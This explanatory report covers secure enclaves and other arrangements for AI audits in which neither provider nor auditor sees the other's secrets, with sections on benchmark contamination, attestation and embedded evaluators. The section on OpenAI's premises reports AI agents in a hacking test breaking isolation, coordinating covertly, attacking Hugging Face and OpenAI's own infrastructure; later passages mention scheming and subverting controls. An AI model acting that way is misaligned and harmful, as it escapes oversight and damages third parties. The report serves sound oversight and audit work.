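# Secure enclaves for AI audits in which neither side sees the other's secrets

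## What a mutually secret audit is and what a secure enclave adds

In an AI audit, an outside party (the auditor) tests an AI system built by another organisation (the provider). The auditor typically sends the system a set of prompts and scores the responses. The provider's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. In a mutually secret audit, or double-blind evaluation, the provider does not see the auditor's test material and the auditor does not see the weights.

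The usual ways of testing a model expose either the auditor's prompts or the provider's weights. Most outside auditors reach a commercial model through the provider's application programming interface (API), a service that takes prompts over the internet and returns the model's answers. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can read every prompt. An auditor could keep its prompts secret by running the model on its own machines. This is easy with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but the provider of a proprietary model would first have to hand the weights over. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading company's weights in readable form just to keep a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) secret. Some evaluators do get weights for other high-stakes tests, but mainly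 those with close ties to the provider, such as people working as its employees.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Both sides can load their secrets into the enclave, which outputs only a result they have agreed on.

### What each side hides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the problem using sets. Let $P_M$ be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information the evaluator needs from the owner to do the work. Similarly, $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if either $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is non-empty, and the problem is mutual if both are. "Information"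 here includes access to models and datasets, as well as assurances, such as that what one side told the other is accurate.

| Who hides it | What | Why | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights and other model internals | Training is expensive, and a thief could misuse the model | Inspecting internals allows stronger tests than reading outputs |
| Provider | Architecture, training and sampling methods | Competitors would gain from them | They help explain why a behaviour appeared |
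| Provider | Training data | Cost, users' personal data, copyright liability | It helps to tell reasoning from recall |
| Provider | Exact model version, and versions without safeguards | Commercial advantage, risk of harm and embarrassment | The auditor needs to know what it tested, and how capable the model is without its safeguards |
| Auditor | Test prompts and answers | The provider could train on them; some hold dangerous information | The provider wants to know that the auditor stays within agreed bounds |
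| Auditor | Methods and metrics | The provider could tune the model to the metric | Same as above |

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, add that auditors may have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a private audit firm could treat its prompts as intellectual property and build a business on them. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the case for secret methods with Volkswagen, which installed software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. They point out that an AI developer would hardly need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

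The provider needs to know that the auditor is doing what they agreed and protecting whatever it can access. The easy way to check is to watch the audit, which exposes the auditor's prompts. The provider has no direct need for the prompts, so if it could get the same assurance another way, much of the conflict over them would go away.

Bucknall and colleagues found that evaluators' privacy is the less protected of the two. Under API testing, the auditor has only the provider's word that nobody is logging the prompts. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers send, but it is unclear whether this covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. Auditors have little power to demand more, because audits are voluntary and a provider that dislikes the terms can decline. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to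 audits could reverse this imbalance at the expense of model security. Most proposals for better audit technology also favored the provider. One required the provider to read and approve all the audit code, and two others, built on cryptographic proofs, assumed that the provider could see the whole audit. These findings come from a position paper's reading of a handful of proposals, and the exact terms on which companies admit auditors are not public, so they are better evidence of where researchers had put their effort than of how auditors fare in practice.

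Keeping the auditor's tests secret makes them hard for anyone else to criticise and prevents the provider from helping to improve them. After one outside audit, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had they known the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the provider could instead give auditors more access and information, and that independence is worth some rediscovery of known facts. The case against secrecy seems strongest for open-ended probing, where expert help matters a lot, and weaker for a fixed set of questions, which is no longer useful once the provider has it.

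### What leaked tests do to scores

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by contaminating models on purpose. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the clean baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the baseline at every level of contamination, because the models had memorised solutions without getting better at mathematics.

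This is partly reassuring for an auditor, because one stray log file in a huge training corpus might not change a score. But a single copy was enough for almost all the models to predict the test text better than the team's extrapolation predicted for a clean model with unlimited computing power. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, while further training on fresh text diluted the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has, and the team trained only one model per setting, so the results don't establish how many leaks would be safe.

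A provider can also raise its score without seeing the exact test questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A provider that connects its model through its own API can collect every prompt the site sends to that model. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. They then compared each version with a fixed rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the same source, using another language model as judge. The win rate rose from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 per cent. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. Old prompts are useful partly because some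 are repeated, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. Most of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the fine-tuning result does not depend on their complaints about how the site treats its entrants.

Those complaints include the 27 private variants that Meta tried on the Arena before it released Llama 4. Trask and colleagues cite that figure when they argue for double-blind testing, but it gives their argument little support, because publishing only the best of many scores is just as effective when the prompts are hidden.

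Earlier work looked for contamination from the outside. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, compared how well 31 open models predicted two mathematics benchmarks in their original wording and in paraphrase. They concluded that about half the models may have trained on the benchmarks' training questions, which is acceptable if the developer documents it. They also said that test questions may have leaked into many models. Qwen-1.8B, for instance, reproduced every sampled five-token sequence in 25 problems from the MATH test set. Trask and colleagues describe the study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which is more than Xu and colleagues claimed for the test questions.

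None of these experiments traces a prompt from an auditor's API call into a provider's next training run. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) maintain that no-logging protocols and contracts have long kept outside test prompts confidential. They may well be right, but the auditor and everyone who relies on the score have had to take this on trust.

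### Four parties and two guarantees

An enclave brings two more parties into the audit. The host, often a cloud company, physically operates the machine. The manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, makes the chip and supplies the keys and certificates used to verify the enclave. One organisation may fill two of the four roles of auditor, provider, host and manufacturer. In the 2026 pilot, Google was both the model provider and the host.

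Anyone who rents a computer normally has to trust the host not to read whatever the machine processes, and not to run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results. An enclave guards against both.

To stop the host from reading the data, the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. By design, a host that physically inspected the memory or the disk would find only encrypted data it couldn't read.

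To stop the host from swapping the program, the manufacturer burns unique secrets into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement that lists cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the software in the enclave. A remote party compares these hashes, known as measurements, with the ones it expects before it sends any data.

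Trask and colleagues say that this makes cheating difficult but not impossible, since the host and the manufacturer would have to collude. They also concede that the whole scheme fails if a chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys. Nor does the hardware correct flaws in the program it protects. If the enclave's software accepts remote logins, an administrator can log in and change the code after the attestation has gone out. The guarantees therefore hold only if all the hardware, firmware and software they rely on, known as the trusted computing base, behaves correctly.

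### From one protected user to two

The enclave described so far protects one customer from one host. In an audit, the auditor and the provider use the same machine and need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain this extra step with the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without either revealing a bank balance.

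The two millionaires first agree on a short program whose source code both can read. The program takes one number from each of them, outputs who has more, deletes the numbers and shuts down. One millionaire starts an enclave containing this program. Both check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running only the agreed program, and they send their balances only after that check.

The hardware's first guarantee prevents the host from reading the numbers. The millionaires cannot read each other's numbers either, because the only program that handles them is one that both have inspected and agreed on. The second guarantee prevents either millionaire, including the one who started the enclave, from replacing that program without the other noticing.

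A double-blind evaluation works in roughly the same way, with weights and test prompts in place of the bank balances. The program runs the model on the prompts and reports a score. This also partly meets the provider's wish for assurance, since the provider can approve the program in advance and has less reason to watch the auditor at work.

An audit is harder than the millionaires' puzzle in two ways. First, the millionaires could read every line of the program, but the provider's code for running the model and the auditor's code for scoring it may themselves be trade secrets. Second, the output can reveal more. A millionaire with 5 million who learns that the other is richer learns only that the other has more than 5 million, whereas full transcripts of a model's responses would reveal much more about the model.

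### Structured transparency and the route to GPU enclaves

The idea of using enclaves this way grew out of a more general theory. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) used the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce a fixed rule about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the count but not how anyone voted. The theory's five components apply to an audit as follows.

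- **Input privacy:** the host runs the model on the prompts without being able to read either.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work back from the result to the prompts or the weights.
- **Input verification:** the weights and prompts come from the party that is supposed to have supplied them.
- **Output verification:** the result comes from the computation that both sides approved.
- **Flow governance:** neither side can change the rules without the other.

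An enclave's two guarantees provide the first of these and much of the fourth. The rest depends on the program and on what the parties agree to.

The same paper names three problems that explain why the older arrangements fail. The copy problem is that nothing technical stops whoever receives information from using it as they like. This is the auditor's difficulty with using an API and the provider's difficulty with handing over weights. The bundling problem is that one fact is hard to share without sharing others. For example, an auditor who wants to know how a model behaves would have to receive the entire model. Bucknall and colleagues consider a trusted intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, which would solve both problems. But this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the intermediary knows more than anyone else and someone has to oversee it.

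In 2020, enclaves were one of many tools for input privacy. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, needed heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without pooling their inputs, needed less computation but much more network traffic. Trask and colleagues thought the field still lacked general-purpose software.

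OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, develops PySyft, an open-source library for running code on data that the code's author cannot see. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is OpenMined's own account of this work. Early uses protected only one side's secrets. In a 2023 project that Beers and Toner describe, outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithm of the video platform Dailymotion by writing code against mock data. The company reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, so the researchers never saw Dailymotion's records, but Dailymotion saw exactly what the researchers were asking. In 2024, a PySyft trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used an enclave to hide material on both sides for the first time, though with a public model and a public dataset as stand-ins. The 2026 pilots used real secrets (a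 proprietary Gemini model and unreleased prompts) on a machine whose protection extended to an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which large models run.

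## Deciding whether to use an enclave or another form of access

An auditor and a provider can choose from roughly six arrangements. The auditor can send prompts through the provider's API under a promise that nobody will log them, or it can work on the provider's premises. The provider can send its weights to a government or neutral facility, or it can attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. The two sides can also compute on encrypted data or load their secrets into an enclave.

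These arrangements differ in cost, in whom each side must trust, and in how deeply the auditor can test the model. Black-box access gives the auditor only the model's outputs, while glass-box access also gives signals from its internal computation. Some audits look beyond the model to training records and what the staff remember.

### API access and transfer of weights

API access is the cheapest option. The auditor needs an account and a contract, can test the largest models, and can adapt each prompt to the last answer. The test is normally black-box. The provider doesn't hand over its weights, but the auditor has to trust it not to keep the prompts and to serve the model it claims to serve. That is a reasonable thing to ask of the auditor if the prompts are public or will be used only once, but it is a lot to ask if the test set is meant to last for years, because leaked questions can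 inflate scores.

When a provider transfers its weights, it has to trust whoever receives them. An auditor with the weights on its own machines can inspect the model's internals or train it further to see which dangerous abilities emerge, without the provider seeing any of this work. But the facility hosting the weights needs enough GPUs to run the model, security as good as the provider's, and usually the provider's own software. Such transfers are rare, and if a neutral operator runs the facility, the question of who oversees the intermediary arises again.

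Beers and Toner think the usual ways of giving outside researchers access scale badly, because they tend to require long legal negotiations, a secure physical site or tight limits on the questions researchers can ask. This is a fair objection to using them for routine audits, but it matters less for a rare, high-stakes test, where months of negotiation may be worth it.

### Computing on encrypted data

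Homomorphic encryption would let the auditor encrypt its prompts and the provider run the model on them without decrypting anything. Only the auditor could decrypt the answers. The weights would stay on the provider's machines, and neither side would have to trust a chip maker. In its basic form, though, the method doesn't show the auditor that the provider used the right model.

Running a language model under homomorphic encryption is difficult because of the amount of arithmetic involved. A standard language model does about one multiplication per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 8 billion weights that writes 500-token answers to 1,000 prompts needs about $8 \times 10^9 \times 500 \times 1000 = 4 \times 10^{15}$ multiplications for the answers alone. Homomorphic encryption turns these into operations on much larger encrypted objects. Common schemes handle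 only addition and multiplication directly, so engineers must approximate the model's other functions. Each operation also adds noise to the encrypted data, and the system must periodically clear that noise, which takes a lot of computation.

In secure multi-party computation, the parties split each secret number into random-looking shares, one for each party, and compute on the shares. They can add two secret numbers without communicating, but multiplying them requires an exchange of messages. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each layer needs just one exchange, which is optimistic. A 500-token answer then takes 16,000 exchanges, one after another, because the model needs each token before it can start on the next. If each round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the parties wait 320 seconds for the network on a single answer. Running many prompts in parallel spreads this delay across them, but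 each prompt adds traffic.

Both methods suit a short, fixed calculation better than a long conversation with a large model. They could in principle return internal signals too, but that would require even more encrypted computation.

A zero-knowledge proof is useful to an auditor who suspects that the provider has swapped the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the auditor's prompt. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. To make the proof, the provider has to express the model's computation as a huge system of equations, which takes far more work than running the model. In the ordinary form of this method, the provider also reads the prompt, so the proof doesn't keep an auditor's test set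 secret.

### What an enclave costs

An enclave runs ordinary model code on an ordinary GPU, so it avoids most of this extra arithmetic. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of work on AI auditing, points out that this figure comes from NVIDIA's H100 measurements, not from the 2026 pilot.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured much higher overheads in *ENCLAVEX*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once with hardware protection switched on for both the processor and the GPU.

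| Measure | What the researchers varied | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput (tokens per second) | Requests handled together, from 1 to 64 | 62.8%, falling to 35.0% |
| Delay between tokens | Requests handled together, from 1 to 64 | 73.9%, falling to 35.2% |
| Delay before the first token | Prompt length, from 32 to 1,024 tokens | 38.3%, falling to 11.2% |

The paper also reports "negligible" overhead, but this is only the overhead from the layer of software that the researchers added to a machine already running in protected mode.

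Much of the slowdown probably comes from encrypting everything sent between the processor and the GPU, which is necessary because the host could tap the link. A small, fast model answering short prompts one at a time spends relatively little time computing between transfers, which would explain why the overhead fell as the work got heavier. It may also explain part of the gap with NVIDIA's figure. An auditor should therefore measure the overhead on its own workload before relying on either number.

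Even the worst of these results would rarely decide whether to use an enclave. If throughput fell by 62.8 per cent, a test that normally takes an hour would take about 2.7 hours. Staff time is a bigger expense. MINT Research reports that Trask and colleagues found the main cost was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. This somewhat weakens the hope that technology would cut the paperwork. Beers and Toner reported that the Dailymotion project went ahead without extensive legal review, but that project protected only the company's secrets.

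Model size is a harder limit. The model in the 2026 pilot fitted on one GPU, and its developers name encrypted clusters of several machines as the next step. An enclave also restricts what the auditor can do without further approval. The auditor can run new prompts through a program that the provider has already approved, but a new kind of measurement needs new code and another approval. In exchange, neither side has to rely on the other's promise of secrecy, though both have to trust the manufacturer and the agreed program, and trust the host not to mount one of the known physical attacks on the hardware.

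### Six days on OpenAI's premises

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

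The team was due to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited it back twice in August, for a total of six days. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. According to MINT Research, the terms also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

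Within those limits, the team did work that no program approved in advance could have done. It started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out that the material was incomplete. On the third visit it received 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the message board, including some it already had. To see what was still missing, the team took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

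Being on site also let the investigators correct a basic misreading of the name "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages. They had taken it for a stage of some joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. One mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. The team could not pursue this promising lead because it fell outside the agreed scope.

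The access had other limits. Most transcripts were extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100. The investigators say no unexplained redaction affected their main conclusions. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, though they stand by what they wrote.

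OpenAI had to trust three outsiders with sensitive transcripts, and the outsiders had to trust OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. An enclave would not have removed the outsiders' need to trust OpenAI, because attestation can show which program processed a set of files but not whether the company supplied all the files.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions that METR now wants outsiders to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that answering them could take weeks or months.

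### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, but the two companies have taken different approaches.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

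METR's appointment was closer to the original promise. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

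OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it stresses its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

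Critics soon objected that this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

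Better evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public can learn least about by other means. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment, and the published terms support that conclusion.

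### Choosing and combining

Sending people to the provider's premises is better when the auditor does not yet know what to look for, because they can ask for a different dataset or learn from an engineer that they have misunderstood a term. An enclave is better when the auditor knows exactly what it wants to run and has good reason to keep it secret from the provider.

Embedded evaluators can also have secret tests. Transluce may run some of its own evaluations at OpenAI, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. If an evaluator used a secret test set on a provider's equipment, keeping the questions secret would depend on the provider's good faith, much as it does with an API. Running only that test in an enclave would protect the questions without changing the rest of the work.

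The two also work well together during a model's training. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished one, because signs of scheming (covertly working against the developer) may be visible midway through training but not at the end. MINT Research describes a suggestion that assessors start with the training data used between two consecutive versions that behave differently. An enclave could run the same test on each version because the questions would stay hidden. If the scores suddenly changed, people with access to the training records could try to find out why.

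None of these methods helps if a provider refuses all access. The pledges are voluntary, and upcoming legal duties, such as the audits Illinois will require of the largest developers from 2028, do not specify which method to use.

| What is secret, and from whom | How deep the test goes | Arrangement | What is feasible in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the auditor; the prompts can be shown to the provider | Outputs, with freedom to improvise | API | Routine, even for the largest models |
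| Weights from the auditor, a fixed test set from the provider | Outputs, plus any internal signals both sides approve | Enclave | Shown for a model that fits on one GPU; needs legal and code review |
| The same, but the parties refuse to rely on a chip maker | Mostly outputs | Encrypted computation | Short calculations on small models; a poor fit for large test sets |
| Weights from the auditor, who doubts which model produced the answer | Outputs, with proof of how the model computed them | Zero-knowledge proof | Heavy work for the provider, which still sees the prompts |
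| The auditor's methods from the provider; the auditor may hold the weights | Full inspection and further training | Government or neutral facility | Rare; needs strong security and the provider's consent |
| Company records from the public, but not from the auditor | Training, logs and staff interviews | Work on the premises | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms the companies negotiate |
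| Company records from the public, and a test set from the provider | Open-ended investigation plus a fixed test | Work on the premises, with an enclave for the test | Each part exists separately; the enclave's size limit still applies |

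## Checking the enclave before any secret is released

After choosing an enclave, the auditor and the provider must each verify remotely that the machine is genuine and runs the agreed software. They do this by checking its attestation, and only then send the keys that unlock the prompts and the weights.

### The roles in attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives standard names to the parties in this exchange. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and applies to any kind of hardware.

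| Role | Task | Who does it in an enclave audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The enclave, including its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The manufacturer for firmware, and whoever builds the software for the rest |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence under a policy set in advance | The auditor and the provider, or a service they choose |
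| Relying party | Decides whether to release a secret | The auditor for the prompts, the provider for the weights |

The simplest arrangement for an audit is for the auditor and the provider, who are both relying parties, to each verify the evidence themselves, so that neither has to accept the other's verdict. A relying party can also forward the evidence to a separate verifier, or the enclave can get a signed verdict from the verifier and present it like a passport. These two options are convenient when many people connect to the same machine, but the relying party has to trust the verifier to be honest.

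### From the chip's secret to a signed report

A chip gets its private signing key from secrets that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, and a short chain of certificates connects that one to a root certificate, which the manufacturer publishes. A verifier that holds the root certificate checks each signature along the chain and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates. If these checks pass, the signature on the report came from a key that the manufacturer recognises as belonging to a genuine chip.

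When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the first piece of software by hashing it before running it. That software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and so on through the operating system's kernel (its core), the start-up programs and the application. Each layer must be measured before it runs, because a malicious layer could otherwise falsify its own measurement.

The chip doesn't need to store every hash separately. It can keep a register that each new measurement $m$ updates as follows, where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings of data:

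$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Since the old value goes into the new one, later software can add to the record but can't remove an entry or change the order. One register can therefore cover dozens of files. A wrong value doesn't reveal which file changed, so the verifier needs an event log that lists the individual measurements. The log doesn't need its own signature, because the verifier can recompute the register from it and compare the result with the signed value.

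Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. An Intel software module first gathers the measurements for the report. A small separate enclave on the same host, the quoting enclave, then confirms that the report originated on that host and signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote. In AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the chip signs the report directly.

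### What the reports contain

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | Hash of the virtual machine's starting memory | Hash of the virtual machine's starting memory | None; the virtual machine loads the model |
| Software loaded later | Four registers, updated as above | No such registers | None |
| Firmware | Hash and security version of Intel's module, and security versions of other components | Security versions of AMD's firmware | Measurements of the GPU's state, with driver and firmware versions |
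| Settings | Debug flag and permitted processor features | Policy, including whether debugging is allowed | Whether confidential mode is on |
| Data supplied for the check | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A nonce (a random number used once) |

The enclave's settings are as important as its hashes. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for Intel's reports, includes a separate field for the debug flag. In debug mode the host can read the enclave's memory, so an auditor should reject a report with this flag set even if every hash matches.

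The software that starts up inside the enclave largely determines what goes into each of Intel's four registers. Umbra, a service that runs on TDX, uses the first for the kernel and the program that loads it, the second for the operating system's files and the third for the application's configuration, and it reserves the fourth. Another service might use a different layout, so a verifier needs to know the layout as well as the expected values. AMD's report has no such registers, but the builder can put hashes of the kernel and start-up files into the starting memory, where the launch measurement covers them.

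Even a complete set of registers can fail to cover everything that affects a program's behaviour. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which Trail of Bits, a security firm, repeatedly found gaps of this kind. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up options can greatly change what a program does. If the measurement omits these settings, the host could change the program's behaviour without changing its hash. In an AI audit, for example, one unmeasured option might turn on logging of every prompt.

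### A fresh report and a private channel

A report's signature stays valid even after the enclave's software changes. A dishonest host could therefore save a report from a correctly configured enclave, change the software and send the old report to the auditor. To prevent this, the auditor first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the enclave includes it in the signed report. An old report would contain a different nonce, so the auditor can reject it.

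The nonce doesn't stop the host from relaying a message. Suppose the host runs the agreed enclave on one machine and a program of its own on another. The auditor connects to the second machine and sends a nonce, which the host passes to the enclave. The enclave returns a genuine, fresh report, which the host forwards to the auditor. If the auditor then sends its prompts down the same connection, they go to the host.

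The solution is to put a public key in the report too. The enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and keeps the private key in its protected memory. The auditor encrypts everything it sends with the public key, so only the enclave can read it. The host can still relay the report, but it can't read the prompts. It can't substitute its own public key either, because that would invalidate the chip's signature.

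Both values must fit in the field for data supplied by the enclave. According to the IETF draft, this field can hold a nonce, a public key or a hash of something larger. An enclave can therefore store $H(n \,\|\, k)$, where $n$ is the nonce and $k$ the public key, and send $k$ separately. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. Umbra uses a variant that hashes the nonce with key material from the encrypted connection.

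In an audit, the provider sends its own nonce and receives a separate report. The auditor and the provider should then compare the public keys they received. If the keys differ, the two sides have reached different copies of the enclave. Their secrets may still be safe, since both copies run the agreed software, but the host has started more copies than anyone agreed to.

### Joining the processor's evidence to the GPU's

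The GPU has its own firmware, memory and signing keys. Schambach and colleagues describe how a verifier checks a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200). At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key partly from measurements of its hardware, and signs the public half with a permanent device identity key. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares them one by one with the report's measurements.

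A valid GPU attestation report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode with known firmware, but not that this GPU is the one attached to the auditor's enclave. A host with two GPUs could forward a report from a properly configured one while connecting the enclave to the other.

Birkholz and colleagues treat such a machine as a composite device, in which one part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and passes it on. Here the lead attester is the protected virtual machine. Its GPU driver sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and the software must check that the GPU in that session is the one that signed the report. The auditor has already measured the driver and this software as part of the virtual machine, so it has reason to believe they carry out the check.

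The virtual machine can then forward both reports or check the GPU's report itself. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a module in the virtual machine's kernel gets the GPU's report from the driver and sends it with the processor's report to an outside service, which releases keys only if both pass. At Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, the start-up program fetches and checks the GPU's report, then adds the result to the evidence that the processor signs, according to Gloria Z. The auditor then has less to check each time, but has to read the start-up program closely enough to know what counts as a pass.

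### Why a hash needs a reproducible build

By this stage the auditor has a list of trustworthy hashes, which on their own reveal very little about what the software does. The auditor can use a hash to check that the software is the same as yesterday's, but nobody can reconstruct the program from it. The auditor therefore needs a reference value that it can connect to source code.

An auditor who compiles the provider's published source may get a different hash from the one the provider said to expect. The auditor can't tell from the hashes alone whether the cause is harmless. Compilers often insert the build time, a folder name or files in an arbitrary order, and any of these can change the hash. So can a hidden function that the provider left out of the published source.

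A reproducible build removes the harmless causes of a mismatch. The developers fix the exact version of every tool and library, and remove anything that depends on when or where the build takes place. Anyone who compiles the source then gets a bit-for-bit identical file and the same measurement. Trask and colleagues point out that not everyone has to rebuild the program. An auditor can delegate this to someone it trusts, and one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Someone still has to read the source, because harmful code can also be built reproducibly.

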